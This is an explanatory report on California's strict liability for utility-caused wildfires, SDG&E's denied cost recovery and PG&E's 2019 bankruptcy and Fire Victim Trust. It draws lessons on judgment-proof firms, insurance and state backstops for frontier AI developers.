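# What utility wildfire liability teaches about AI developers and catastrophic harm

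## Basic ideas about liability, insolvency and regulated utilities

Electric utilities provide a service that almost everyone needs, but in dry, windy weather their equipment sometimes starts a fire that costs more than the company is worth. California has dealt with this problem since 2007. Its courts made utilities pay for fires even when they had not been careless, its largest utility went bankrupt, and the state then set up a fund to help pay later claims. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, may present lawmakers with a similar problem, a widely used product with a small chance of causing far more harm than its maker could pay for. The wildfire record is useful because California tried several remedies in turn on companies it could not do without.

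Power lines started about 9% of California's wildfires from 2011 to 2020, according to the CPUC's *Senate Bill 254 Information and Recommendations* (2026), a report by the state's utility regulator. But they started 4 of the 11 fires from those years that rank among the state's 20 most destructive. *Wildfire Costs in California* (Kousky, Greig and colleagues, 2018) attributes the difference to wind. Strong winds bring down lines and blow branches into them, and they also spread the flames and stretch fire crews. A utility's fire losses are therefore rare but large, and its managers can learn little from an ordinary year about how severe the losses in a bad year will be.

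### How a utility earns its money

An investor-owned utility is a shareholder-owned company with a local monopoly on delivering power. A regulator sets its prices. California's three large investor-owned utilities are Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), Southern California Edison, and San Diego Gas & Electric. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, or the commission) regulates them. In return for its monopoly, each company must serve every customer in its territory, including those in the remote mountain towns where a fallen wire is most dangerous. Together, the three companies run about 48,000 miles of overhead line through districts that the state classes as high fire threat.

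The CPUC's *Understanding Electric Rates* explains that a utility charges its customers, the ratepayers, for operating costs such as wages, tree-trimming and purchased electricity, without adding a profit. It earns its profit on what it builds, such as poles, wires and substations. Shareholders fund the construction, and the commission lets the utility charge enough to pay them a capped return. In 2025 that return was a little over 10% a year for each of the three utilities, and a proposal that November would have cut it to just under 10%, according to a news report carried by 95.3 The Beach.

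A company can also profit by spending less than it forecast. The commission approves most spending plans for four years at a time, and a utility that runs its system for less than the plan allowed may keep the difference. As the commission points out, this gives utilities a reason to operate efficiently. It also rewards them for inspecting fewer poles, as long as no fire results.

A regulated utility cannot raise its own prices to cover an unexpected bill. It has to ask its regulator for cost recovery, which is permission to charge a cost to ratepayers instead of shareholders. For fire damages, the regulator decides through a prudence review, an inquiry into whether the utility acted reasonably.

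### Who pays for a fire

If a power line falls and burns down a house, the owner's insurer usually pays first. Kousky and colleagues cite an industry estimate that 95% of American homeowners have a policy. The owner bears any loss the policy doesn't cover. The California Earthquake Authority's *Enhancing California’s Resiliency to Natural Catastrophes* (2026) cites assessments after past fires in which most owners who lost a whole house had too little coverage to rebuild it.

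The insurer then brings a subrogation claim to recover what it paid its customer from whoever caused the loss. The owner can sue for losses the insurer didn't cover. If the utility is liable, its liability insurance pays up to the policy limit, which the damages from a big fire soon exceed. In 2018 PG&E faced costs of at least $2.5 billion from the previous year's fires, and its insurance covered about $840 million.

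In the prudence review, the commission decides who pays the remainder. Ratepayers pay if the commission finds that the company acted reasonably, and shareholders pay if it finds otherwise. If the bill is more than the shareholders' money can cover, the company may go bankrupt. Victims and their insurers then go partly unpaid, and taxpayers, who already pay for much of the firefighting, bear some of the cost. After a presidentially declared disaster, the Federal Emergency Management Agency also covers at least 75% of the cost of repairing public buildings and infrastructure, according to RAND's *Allocating Costs for California Wildfires* (2019).

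Ratepayers pay for part of the wildfire risk in advance, even where shareholders would bear the loss itself. Investors who fear fire losses want a higher return before they will put money in, and federal law requires the commission to allow a return in line with that of other businesses facing similar risks. The CPUC, arguing for others to share the burden, counts more than $9 billion of wildfire costs in customers' bills for 2024, for prevention as well as damages, and calls utilities and their customers "wildfire insurers with no policy limit".

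### When the harm is larger than the company

Strict liability requires a defendant to pay for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care, while negligence requires payment only if it failed to take such care. California's courts apply strict liability to property damage from utility fires under a constitutional doctrine called inverse condemnation, but claims for pain and suffering still require proof of negligence.

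The economic case for strict liability is that a company which pays for all the harm it does will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. That holds only if the company can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyses parties that are judgment-proof, meaning that they cannot pay the full damages they might owe and so are not fully deterred by them. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as if it would cause only $30,000. Shavell also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses because it can lose no more than its assets. Summers (1983) and Landes and Posner (1984) had already analysed the same weakness, according to Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*.

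In Shavell's model a party chooses a level of care, x, measured by what it costs. More care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). If the accident would do harm H, society does best when the total x + p(x)H is as small as possible. A party with assets A, smaller than H, and no particular aversion to risk will minimise x + p(x)A instead, because A is the most it can lose. A rule for any single precaution follows. If the precaution cuts the yearly probability of disaster by Δp, the firm will spend on it only while its yearly cost is below

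Δp × min(H, A)

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. Society would want the firm to spend up to Δp × H.

Suppose a utility has $2 billion, a possible fire would do $10 billion of damage, and a precaution would cut the yearly chance of the fire from 2% to 1%. The precaution is worth $100 million a year to society (1% of $10 billion), but only $20 million a year to the firm (1% of $2 billion), because the firm can't lose more than it has. If the precaution costs $50 million a year, the firm won't take it, because doing so would lose it money. If the fire would instead do $100 billion of damage, the precaution would be worth $1 billion a year to society, but still only $20 million to the firm.

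For a company that has borrowed heavily, A is better read as the owners' equity than as total assets, which widens the gap further.

Shavell finds that the shortfall is smaller under negligence. A company that takes reasonable care then owes nothing, so a precaution that meets that standard removes its whole expected liability rather than part of it. If a court would count the precaution above as reasonable care, a firm that skips it can expect to lose 2% of $2 billion, or $40 million a year, while a firm that takes it loses only the cost of the precaution. The firm will therefore pay up to $40 million a year for it, twice as much as under strict liability but still well short of $100 million. This assumes that a court can determine what reasonable care was, which is hard where there is no agreed good practice.

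A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, disputes that ranking. Shavell treated care as effort rather than money to set aside the fact that spending on precautions leaves less money to compensate victims. He thought this effect was unimportant. In the later paper's model, care costs money, and strict liability produces more care than negligence does. Inspections and insulated wire cost money, so the objection is relevant to utilities. Under either rule, though, the company still cannot lose more than it has.

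Liability insurance could correct this problem, but a company with few assets has little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for $100,000 of harm, 70% of the premium would go towards losses he would never have had to pay. A legislature can make insurance compulsory, but whether that improves safety depends on whether the insurer can observe its client's precautions. If it can, it will charge less when the precautions are good, and because the premium reflects the whole expected harm, the client will again have the right incentive to take care.

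When an insurer cannot observe a firm's precautions, insurance creates moral hazard, meaning that the firm takes less care because someone else bears part of the loss. Shavell imagines a utility worth $200 million that has to carry a $1 billion policy. It may well skip inspections and staff training that do not affect its premium, because the policy protects the $200 million it would otherwise stand to lose. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reaches the same conclusion about insurers who cannot observe care. He adds that such requirements can shut out poorer firms whose activity would have been worthwhile. Governments are also subject to moral hazard. RAND argues that generous federal rebuilding money gives cities and counties less reason to reduce their own fire losses.

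The remaining option is direct regulation, which requires a company to take specified precautions regardless of its assets. Shavell sees two limits. The rules can be no better than the regulator's knowledge, and a company that obeys them still does not pay for the harm its activity causes, so it may do too much of that activity. The second limit matters less for a utility, which has a legal duty to serve and little say in how many miles of power line it runs.

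### Three aims that pull apart

Any mechanism for handling these losses should compensate victims, keep the service running, and reward safety. California's legislature set similar goals when it ordered a study of the system in 2025. The California Wildfire Fund's *SB 254 Natural Catastrophe Resilience Study* lists, among other goals, fair and fast compensation, utilities that are accountable for safety, and utilities financially sound enough to raise capital cheaply.

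An arrangement can do well on one of these and badly on another. The table applies the rule above to the same $10 billion fire. A "backstop" is a promise, usually by the state, to pay losses above what companies and insurers can cover.

| Arrangement | Victims receive | Company loses | Yearly value of the precaution to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | At most $2 billion | $2 billion | $20 million |
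| Liability with a state backstop | $10 billion | $2 billion | $20 million |
| Backstop, with the company's loss capped at $500 million | $10 billion | $500 million | $5 million |

By this arithmetic, safety does not fall if the state pays the victims in full, because the company still loses everything it has. Safety falls when the state also protects the company from that loss. The figures are only illustrative, and they leave out lenders and insurers, who may watch a company less closely once the state backs it.

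Even so, protecting the company can help its customers and fire survivors, not only its shareholders. A utility in financial distress has less to spend on safe operation and pays more to borrow, and its customers cover the difference. In bankruptcy, it answers to a judge whose main responsibility is to creditors, while fire survivors wait longer to be paid and may receive less. The California Earthquake Authority makes this argument, and it has a stake in the matter because it administers the Wildfire Fund, which the state set up to reimburse utilities for claims from fires their equipment caused.

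### What AI policy researchers took from the utilities

AI policy researchers have studied these companies before. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called for case studies of safety standards in other industries, to inform possible standards for AI. Several dozen resulted, according to *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards*, a 2024 post that published many of them. One, on California's utilities and wildfire, took about 65 hours, including interviews with four people who knew the field, so it is better read as an informed sketch than as a full history. Its writer saw several similarities to AI: a handful of companies create the risk, nobody can remove it entirely, and for years neither the companies nor their regulators knew how large it was or which precautions worked.

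The lessons were mostly cautionary. Standards took five to ten years or more after the danger became clear to have a real effect on all the utilities. Fires that look like warnings in hindsight changed little, and only the worst disasters led to strict rules. According to a proposal from Brookings (2024), most utilities across the country had likewise taken no visible steps, even basic ones, until they caused a major fire themselves. California's regulators also had less leverage than their powers suggested. The state issues a yearly safety certificate that a utility badly needs for its credit, but refusing one could raise everyone's electricity prices. When the case study was published, the state had never refused one, and in 2020 it had issued certificates to utilities whose fire plans it considered seriously deficient.

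The case study focused on safety standards and said much less about who pays for the damage after a fire. No published work appears to extend the comparison with AI developers to bankruptcy, compensation funds and liability limits, so anyone drawing lessons about these has to infer most of them. The people interviewed for the case study thought liability had influenced the companies far more than fines had, though unevenly. San Diego Gas & Electric began working seriously on fire prevention after its equipment started a destructive fire in 2007, but PG&E, which was under the same strict liability, spent much of the next decade resisting tighter rules.

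## San Diego Gas & Electric's 2007 fires and strict liability without cost recovery

San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) spent $2.4 billion resolving claims from three fires that its equipment started in October 2007. California's courts impose strict liability for such fires partly because a utility can spread the cost among its customers. The state utilities commission refused SDG&E's request to recover $379 million of the $2.4 billion from its customers.

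### From taking property to damaging it

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". Normally the government starts the process by condemning the property, such as a strip of land for a road, and then pays the owner. In inverse condemnation, the owner starts it by suing over property that a public undertaking has already taken or damaged.

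California's first constitution, of 1849, required payment only when the government physically invaded someone's land. A revision in 1879 added the words "or damaged", as Jacoby (2022) explains in *Burning Down the House*. Other states were making similar changes. Gradwohl, in *Electric Utility-Caused Wildfire Damages*, counts 27 with such clauses, most dating from a period when cities were regrading streets and leaving houses well above the new road or partly buried beside it. The clauses gave property owners a claim they often lacked otherwise, because federal courts rarely treat a single accidental injury as a taking, and a state's immunity from suit often blocks an ordinary damages claim.

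In 1965 the California Supreme Court read the new words broadly, holding that a public body must pay for any physical injury to real property caused by a public work "as deliberately designed and constructed", whether or not the injury was foreseeable. The court reasoned that it would be unfair for a few owners to bear the cost of something that benefits everyone.

### How the rule reached private companies

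In October 1993, strong wind broke a Southern California Edison power line in San Bernardino County. The loose wire touched a higher-voltage line, the surge destroyed a piece of protective equipment on a nearby pole, and hot fragments set fire to the brush below. A jury found Edison negligent and awarded a couple named Barham $400,500. The Barhams appealed because the trial judge had rejected their claim for inverse condemnation, which would have brought them more money. They won, and the appeal court held in *Barham v. Southern Cal. Edison Co.* (Ramirez, 1999) that a shareholder-owned utility could be liable for inverse condemnation as if it were a public body.

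In a second appeal, over a much smaller accident, the court settled that fault was irrelevant. In 2006 a large bird got past Edison's bird guards and touched a live wire and grounded equipment at the same time. The current burned a telephone company's underground cables. Edison argued that it should be liable only if it had acted unreasonably, the test that courts use for flood-control works. In *Pacific Bell Telephone Co. v. Southern California Edison Co.* (Chaney, 2012), the court rejected the comparison because a levee protects people from a danger that would exist without it, whereas the power line created the danger.

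The two opinions together contain an argument with three premises, one of which is that the power line serves the public. The circuit in the Barhams' case supplied more than 1,000 households, whereas an earlier court had treated a utility trench serving a 16-lot subdivision as a private use.

Another premise is that the utility holds delegated public power. It can force landowners to sell it land for its lines, and the state protects its monopoly. Courts had already held city-owned utilities liable for very similar fires, and Ramirez saw no rational basis for treating a homeowner differently because shareholders owned the utility. Chaney cited the monopoly to distinguish Edison from ordinary private defendants, who would seem to include AI developers.

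The remaining premise is that the utility can spread the loss through its prices, as a city can through taxes. Edison objected that it had no power to tax and could not raise its prices without the commission's approval. Chaney replied that Edison had offered no evidence that the commission would refuse. The judgment was for $123,842, so the court had little reason to consider a bill ten thousand times as large.

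### The 2007 fires and the commission's refusal

The Witch, Guejito and Rice fires destroyed more than 1,300 homes, killed two people and injured 40 firefighters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego utility customers won’t have to foot costs from 2007 wildfires* (2017). The Witch fire, by far the most destructive, began on 21 October along a 14-mile power line through remote country. The area was under a Red Flag Warning, the weather service's alert for extreme fire conditions.

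According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Denying Application* (2017), the line short-circuited at 8:53 a.m., 11:22 a.m. and 12:23 p.m. that day. Each time, automatic equipment cut the current and restored it ten seconds later. State investigators concluded that hot particles from the third fault lit the grass, and a pilot saw the fire at 12:29. SDG&E's control room, which was busy with another fire threatening a major transmission line, learned of the new fire at 1:10. It did not shut off the faulty line until 3:27, after a fourth fault.

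Insurance covered $1.1 billion of the $2.4 billion. Cox Communications, whose cable was involved in the Guejito fire, and three contractors contributed $824 million. SDG&E assigned part of the remainder to federally regulated charges and offered to absorb $42 million itself. In September 2015 it asked the commission to let it collect the last $379 million from customers, which would have added $1.67 a month to a typical household's bill for six years.

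The commission applied the prudence standard of the time. A utility had to prove that it had used reasonable judgment, given what it knew or should have known when it acted, and had followed good utility practice. In November 2017 the commissioners voted 5–0 that SDG&E had failed to prove this for any of the fires.

Much of the dispute was about the weather. SDG&E argued that no reasonable precaution would have been enough because the winds were unprecedented. Its expert and one hired by a customer group, the Utility Consumers' Action Network, produced very different estimates of the gusts where the fires began.

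| Fire | Failing the commission found | Gusts, SDG&E's expert | Gusts, customer group's expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witch | Left the line on for six and a half hours after the first fault | 78–87 mph | 43 mph |
| Guejito | Failed for about six years to notice that its wire was too close to a Cox cable | 59–68 mph | 57 mph |
| Rice | Did not trim a fast-growing tree within the time its contractor had advised | 70–75 mph | 34 mph |

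The commission preferred the lower figures because the customer group's expert had checked his model against readings taken in 2007, while SDG&E's expert had discarded many of those readings as too low. It added that the weather would not have excused the company's failings in any case.

SDG&E complained that the commission was demanding perfection. The commission denied this, but following common practice gave the utility little protection. The commission accepted that automatically restoring the current was standard in the industry, and still found it unreasonable to leave this line on for so long. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had found that SDG&E acted reasonably and had approved the part of the cost under federal control, a company executive said in Fox Business' *San Diego utility can't pass 2007 fire costs onto customers*. If two regulators could disagree about the same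 fires, a utility could hardly predict whether it would recover its costs from the next one.

PG&E's shares fell by as much as 3.7% on the vote, according to Insurance Journal's *Fallout for PG&E from California Wildfire Could Have Been Limited by Vote* (2017). The company was facing claims from fires in California's wine country the month before the vote.

### Why neither the courts nor the commission gave way

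PG&E and Edison had joined the San Diego case in its last months. They argued, with SDG&E's support, that if courts impose strict liability because a utility can spread its losses, the commission must let it spread them, whether or not it acted prudently. The commission answered that the basis of liability was irrelevant to a prudence review. It also pointed out that no court had held SDG&E strictly liable. A judge had allowed homeowners to plead inverse condemnation, and the company had then settled.

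The commission denied SDG&E's request for a rehearing in July 2018, and the utility petitioned the state Court of Appeal. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that SDG&E's petition accused the commission of putting utilities in a "whipsaw". The court denied the petition that November, holding in *San Diego Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (2018) that state law required the commission to review prudence before it raised prices. The court added that SDG&E could have passed on the costs if it had been prudent, whatever the liability rule.

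Edison then made the reverse argument in court. Facing hundreds of lawsuits over the 2017 Thomas fire, it said the commission's refusal to let San Diego Gas & Electric recover its costs proved that a private utility could not count on spreading its losses, so inverse condemnation should not apply to it. The test case involved an avocado farm, whose $1.75 million judgment depended on the appeal. The California Court of Appeal rejected Edison's argument in *Simple Avo Paradise Ranch, LLC v. Southern California Edison Company* (2024). The judges said that one refusal did not show the commission would also refuse Edison, and that the earlier cases had never assumed a utility could raise prices at will. They left Edison some room to argue at trial that the refusal mattered.

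Both positions can stand because the court and the commission rule at different times. A court rules on liability before the commission has reviewed the costs, so it can say that recovery is still possible. The commission reviews them years later and asks only whether the company was careful, and no one is responsible for checking that the loss was actually spread.

The result is less contradictory than the utilities claimed. Victims can recover without proving fault, and the commission considers fault later, in its prudence review. For a solvent utility, this works much like a negligence rule with the burden of proof reversed, because the company bears the loss unless it can show that it was careful. Neither the courts nor the commission described it this way, but it follows from their rulings. There is a good reason to make shareholders pay for carelessness, though not the one the courts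 gave. The utilities' complaint is strongest for a company that was careful but cannot prove it to a regulator years later.

### What the *Oroville* case requires

In 2019 the California Supreme Court reconsidered what a claimant must show about causation. Raw sewage had backed up into a dental office in Oroville after roots blocked a public sewer. The dentists had never installed a legally required valve that would have prevented or greatly reduced the damage. Lower courts held the city liable because its sewer had failed to work as intended.

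The Supreme Court reversed the lower courts in *City of Oroville v. Superior Court* (Cuéllar, 2019), which sets two requirements for inverse condemnation. The damage must come from an inherent risk of the public work as its owner deliberately designed, built or maintained it. That risk must also be a substantial cause of the damage, so that the damage was the probable or necessary result and not merely connected to the work in some way. The court warned against treating inverse condemnation as "absolute liability", which could make useful public works too expensive to build.

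This narrows the doctrine but probably does little to protect power companies, because Cuéllar counts maintenance policy among the deliberate choices that create inherent risk. A public body may sensibly decide to save money by repairing things only when they break, but it must pay for the resulting damage, and the owner of a burned house does not have to show that the decision was unreasonable.

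In the avocado farm's case, Edison argued that if its own negligence had caused the Thomas fire, the fire was avoidable and so not an inherent risk of its system. The California Court of Appeal disagreed. The plaintiffs alleged that Edison had missed its own targets for inspecting and repairing old poles, and had changed its software to class 9% of poles as needing work instead of 22%. If true, Edison had chosen to save money on maintenance. The court decided only that the claim could go ahead, and Edison could still contest the facts at trial.

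*Oroville* may help a utility more when the claimant contributed to the loss. A homeowner who ignored a legal duty to clear brush around the house is somewhat like the dentists who had not installed their valve. This is only an analogy, and it is weaker if the fire would have destroyed the house even with the brush cleared.

### What a claimant gains and must still prove

A property owner who sues for inverse condemnation does not have to prove carelessness, and can recover legal fees and interest as well as damages. In the bird case, these additions raised $74,767 in damages to a judgment of $123,842, an increase of about two-thirds. The Barhams appealed after winning on negligence because they wanted to recover fees and interest too.

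The owner must still show that the utility's equipment served the public and caused the damage in the way *Oroville* requires. Inverse condemnation covers only property, so people who are burned or whose relatives die must bring separate claims and prove fault. Anyone seeking punitive damages must also bring a separate claim and, under California law, prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Lawsuits after a large fire therefore usually combine inverse condemnation with fault-based claims, so the company's conduct remains in dispute even though part of its liability does not depend on it.

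### Whether California should abolish the rule

California appears to be the only state that clearly allows these claims against private utilities, according to *Wildfire Liability in California*, a primer from the environmental law blog Legal Planet. The utilities want a negligence standard instead. They say they pay for fires even when they have followed every safety rule, and that investors may withdraw.

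Jacoby supports the change and also argues that strict liability is unfair to some customers. It raises everyone's electricity prices, including those of people in cities, while people who choose to live in fire-prone areas add to the danger without paying for the extra risk. Almost 15% of California's 13.5 million homes are in areas of severe fire risk. This objection is reasonable, but a negligence rule would address it only by making victims or their insurers bear the losses from fires that utilities cause without negligence.

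A state task force also recommended a fault-based standard in 2019. The legislature instead kept strict liability, created the Wildfire Fund, and made the prudence test easier for utilities to pass. Gradwohl defends this as the better balance because it protects property owners while moving part of the burden from careful utilities to customers. Legal Planet argues that lawmakers could not change the liability rule because it comes from the state constitution.

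One argument for keeping strict liability is that it can get victims paid sooner. By the time SDG&E asked the commission for cost recovery in 2015, it had resolved the claims behind the request. The dispute over whether it had been careful then took more than three years, with rival wind experts and an appeal. Under a negligence rule, homeowners might have had to win a similar dispute before they were paid. It is unclear from the settlements how much time strict liability saved them, and by 2015 eight years had already passed since the fires.

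The other main argument concerns precautions that a court cannot easily judge. Under negligence, a company gains little from taking a precaution that no one will later recognise as part of its duty. On the day of the Witch fire, equipment at SDG&E's substations had recorded roughly where on the line the faults were occurring, but the company did not retrieve the data until the next day. It said retrieving the data would have taken an engineer about an hour and a half. It is hard to decide whether a reasonable utility in 2007 would have retrieved the data that day, but a company that expects to pay for any fire it causes has a reason to do so either way.

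Strict liability encourages a utility to take precautions that outsiders can't see only to the extent that its shareholders expect to bear the loss. Yet the courts justified the rule by supposing that customers would share that loss. Customer groups in the San Diego case argued that letting SDG&E recover its costs from customers would create moral hazard. The commission never ruled on the point because it had already refused recovery on other grounds.

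## The PG&E bankruptcy of 2019 and 2020

Unlike San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E), PG&E did not have enough money to settle its fire claims first and argue afterwards about who should bear the cost. In January 2019, after two years of destructive fires, it filed for bankruptcy with an estimated $30 billion of fire liabilities, more than twelve times what SDG&E had paid. It kept supplying power and left bankruptcy 17 months later. Part of the compensation for people whose homes had burned was in PG&E shares.

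### The fires and the worn hook

In October 2017, strong winds drove fires through Northern California's wine country and killed more than 40 people. State investigators blamed PG&E's equipment for 17 of that year's fires, according to Claims Journal. They attributed the year's most destructive fire, the Tubbs fire, to a private property owner's electrical system, but the victims' lawyers disputed the finding and pursued claims against PG&E.

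The Camp Fire began on 8 November 2018. According to the Butte County District Attorney's *The Camp Fire Public Report* (2020), PG&E's control centre recorded an interruption on a high-voltage line in the Feather River Canyon at 6:15 that morning. About five minutes later, a PG&E employee driving through the canyon saw light from a fire at the foot of a transmission tower. The canyon had no mobile phone service, so he radioed colleagues, whose emergency call reached the state fire service at 6:25. The fire reached Paradise, seven miles away, in less than an hour and a half.

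The fire destroyed about 18,800 buildings, including 13,696 single-family houses. The state fire service counted 85 deaths (UPI, 2019), while the prosecutor counted 84 that the fire caused directly.

A C-shaped hook on the tower had snapped, and the live cable it held swung against the steel and threw off sparks. The hook was nearly a century old, and decades of hanging in a windy canyon had worn it through, according to KPBS. PG&E had faced strict liability for years, but the commission's investigators found that it had long failed to inspect the tower up close despite signs of possible problems, according to KQED's *State probe says PG&E missed deadly flaw on line*. The hook hung about 47 feet above the ground, and PG&E told the commission that it had not inspected the tower by drone before the fire.

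### Claims, assets and insurance

PG&E had about $840 million of insurance for the 2017 fires and $1.4 billion for the Camp Fire, together around 7% of the $30 billion. Its bankruptcy petition listed $71 billion of assets and $52 billion of debts, which left the owners less than $20 billion on paper. Most of the assets were poles, wires and power stations that customers relied on, and PG&E could hardly sell those to pay claims.

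PG&E also could not count on recovering the money from its customers. The commission had refused SDG&E's request to charge customers for wildfire costs just over a year earlier, and such reviews took years. The utilities had spent most of 2018 asking legislators to change the strict liability rule, without success.

PG&E's earlier bankruptcy, in 2001, had been simpler. Wholesale power prices had risen above what the company could charge its customers. Most of the creditors were lenders and power suppliers, and PG&E repaid them in full with money from customers' later bills.

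### How Chapter 11 works

Chapter 11 of American bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while it agrees with its creditors on what it will pay them. Filing halts almost every lawsuit against the company, so the fire cases in California's courts stopped when PG&E filed on 29 January 2019. Victims instead had to submit claims to the bankruptcy court by a deadline that the judge extended to the end of that year, according to the Fire Victim Trust's *Basic Information*. Anyone who missed the deadline needed the court's permission to submit a claim. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that roughly 70,000 people and businesses filed claims.

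The company's managers normally stay in charge. They must pay new bills, such as wages and purchased electricity, ahead of old debts, which gives workers and suppliers a reason to keep dealing with a bankrupt company. New lenders get similar priority. PG&E arranged a $5.5 billion loan on these terms, according to ElevenFlo's *PG&E Corporation Chapter 11 wildfire restructuring*, an online summary of the case. Customers' power supply did not depend on how the creditors' negotiations went.

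The court then has to find out how much the company owes. It cannot hold 70,000 trials, so a judge may estimate the total. In PG&E's case, a federal district judge was to estimate the victims' claims, because the law bars bankruptcy judges from valuing injury and death claims. The largest uncertainty was whether PG&E had caused the Tubbs fire. If it had not, the total would fall by billions of dollars. Dennis Montali, the bankruptcy judge, allowed a state jury to decide the question. PG&E settled with the victims before either proceeding finished, so no court decided who caused the Tubbs fire or what all the claims were worth.

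Next, the company writes a plan that sorts its creditors into classes. Lenders with collateral come first. Unsecured creditors, including fire victims, hold only a promise or a legal claim and share what is left. Shareholders come last. The plan the court eventually confirmed (PG&E, 2020) put local governments, insurers and individual victims in separate classes, so the company could settle with each on different terms.

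Each class that stands to lose something votes on the bankruptcy plan. PG&E needed two-thirds of the victims who voted to support its plan, according to BloombergQuint's *PG&E Fire Victims Vote to Approve Power Giant’s Bankruptcy*. If a class of unsecured creditors votes no, the judge can still approve the plan, but generally only if that class is paid in full or the shareholders keep nothing. The victims' support was therefore valuable to PG&E's shareholders. Once the judge confirms a plan, it binds everyone, including those who opposed it, and the company owes nothing on the old claims beyond what the plan provides.

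### The settlements and the vote

PG&E reached its three fire settlements between June and December 2019. They totaled $25.5 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PG&E fire victims approve power giant’s bankruptcy plan* (2020).

| Creditors | Agreed amount | Form of payment |
|---|---|---|
| Local governments and other public bodies | $1 billion | Cash |
| Insurers with subrogation claims | $11 billion | Cash |
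| Individual victims and businesses | $13.5 billion | Half cash, half PG&E shares |

The insurers had put their claims at about $20 billion, so they settled for roughly 55% of that. This was a smaller percentage than the victims would eventually receive, but the insurers knew the amount in 2019. Some had already sold their claims to investment funds at a discount. State senator Josh Becker later told colleagues in a hearing recorded by CalMatters that some investors had made billions of dollars from the bankruptcy.

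The victims had to bear the risk of PG&E's shares, and many objected. Three members of the official committee representing them resigned in protest. The committee tried to send victims a notice urging them to wait before voting because important terms were still being negotiated, but Montali refused to allow it. Some victims alleged that a lawyer for the largest group of them had a conflict of interest, but the judge rejected the complaint as unfounded.

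More than 85% of the victims who voted accepted the plan, according to Utility Dive's *PG&E enters last stretch of bankruptcy deadline as plan confirmation hearing begins*. Some ballots had arrived late, and KQED reported that the margin was too small to remove every doubt about the delays, though the official who supervised the count said only one in six late responses came from opponents.

The result does not show that most victims thought the offer fair, because they had other reasons to accept it. Refusing would have meant a further dispute over how much PG&E owed, with their lawsuits still frozen. A state law passed in 2019 also gave PG&E until 30 June 2020 to resolve its bankruptcy if it wanted to use the new Wildfire Fund. Being shut out of the fund would have lowered the value of PG&E's shares for all holders, including the victims. Montali confirmed the plan on 20 June.

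### The Fire Victim Trust

On 1 July 2020 the plan transferred all the individual claims to a new Fire Victim Trust. Victims could then claim only against the trust, and PG&E's contribution was fixed. The trust handled claims from the Camp Fire, 22 fires in 2017, and the Butte fire of 2015.

Victims sent in a questionnaire and evidence of their losses. The trust's staff valued each claim under California law, including claims for injury, lost income and emotional distress. A victim could accept the award or ask for another review. Everyone who accepted an award received the same percentage of it, regardless of when the trust reviewed their claim. Cathy Yanni, who took charge of the trust in July 2022, explained in *Letter from the Trustee* (2023) that the bankruptcy rules required this equal treatment.

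PG&E had promised the Fire Victim Trust $13.5 billion, but the trust opened with about $9.7 billion. Its audited accounts (2023) show $5.39 billion in cash and 477 million shares worth $4.31 billion, or about $9 each. PG&E paid another $1.35 billion in cash during 2021 and 2022, which brought the cash to about half of the promised sum. For the shares to supply the other half, their price had to rise to about $14, according to United Policyholders' *After years of deadly fires, PG&E again vows to do better*.

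The trustee could sell the shares at once for too little or make the victims wait. He began selling in January 2022, and he and his successor spread the sales over nearly two years. The trust had announced its first proportional payment, 30% of each accepted award, in March 2021 (Fire Victim Trust, 2021). It raised the total to 70% three and a half years later (Fire Victim Trust, 2024), and the last payment, in October 2026, brought it to 71.25% (Fire Victim Trust, 2026).

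| Payments from | Share of award paid in total | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2021 | 30% | PG&E had paid in most of its cash |
| 1 February 2022 | 45% | First sale of shares, a day earlier |
| 30 January 2023 | 60% | Further share sales, with over 91% of claims decided |
| 25 April 2024 | 66% | Sale of the last shares |
| 24 October 2024 | 70% | Nearly all claims final |
| 14 October 2026 | 71.25% | Settlement money received from a tree-trimming contractor |

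The trust valued all the claims at $19.57 billion and had paid out $13.96 billion by the end of October 2026. The Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *Electrical corporations* (2026) describes the tie to PG&E's share price as a problem for victims. The tie did hurt them, but it explains the delay in payments better than it explains why payments fell short of the claims. Between January 2022 and April 2023 the trust sold 350 million shares for $4.99 billion, an average of about $14.26 per share, which was slightly more than the settlement had assumed. The trust also paid out more than the promised $13.5 billion.

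The trust fell short mainly because PG&E had settled for a fixed sum before anyone had valued the claims. Even $13.5 billion in cash in 2020 would have covered only about 69% of the awards, before interest and costs. But the trust could have paid much of that sooner, and without the risk that another disaster would ruin the value of PG&E's shares. The victims bore that risk for up to three and a half years, and the share price happened to recover.

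The shares also gave victims a financial interest in the success of the company that had burned their homes. A strict commission decision on PG&E's prices, or a heavy penalty for a new fire, could have reduced their compensation. In 2021 and 2022 the trust paid a law firm about $650,000 to monitor the commission.

Running the trust cost $38.7 million in its first six months, according to Connecticut Public (2021), then $93.3 million in 2021 and $96.4 million in 2022. Most of the money went to the claims processing firm, which had 568 people working on claims in 2021. John Trotter, the first trustee, charged $1,500 an hour and hoped to keep administrative costs close to 1%, Claims Journal (2021) reported. Yanni put the cost for 2022 alone at about 0.65% of the fund's value. Costs through the end of 2022, excluding what victims paid their own lawyers, totaled about 1.6% of everything the trust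 eventually paid to victims.

Even so, the early spending caused anger because the trust paid overheads before it paid compensation. By April 2021 it had sent victims about $141 million, barely 1% of the promised sum, according to Insurance Journal (2021). Will Abrams, a Tubbs fire survivor, asked the court for a fuller account of the trust's spending, and Montali ordered one, according to The Press Democrat's *Federal judge orders more transparency from Fire Victim Trust on spending*.

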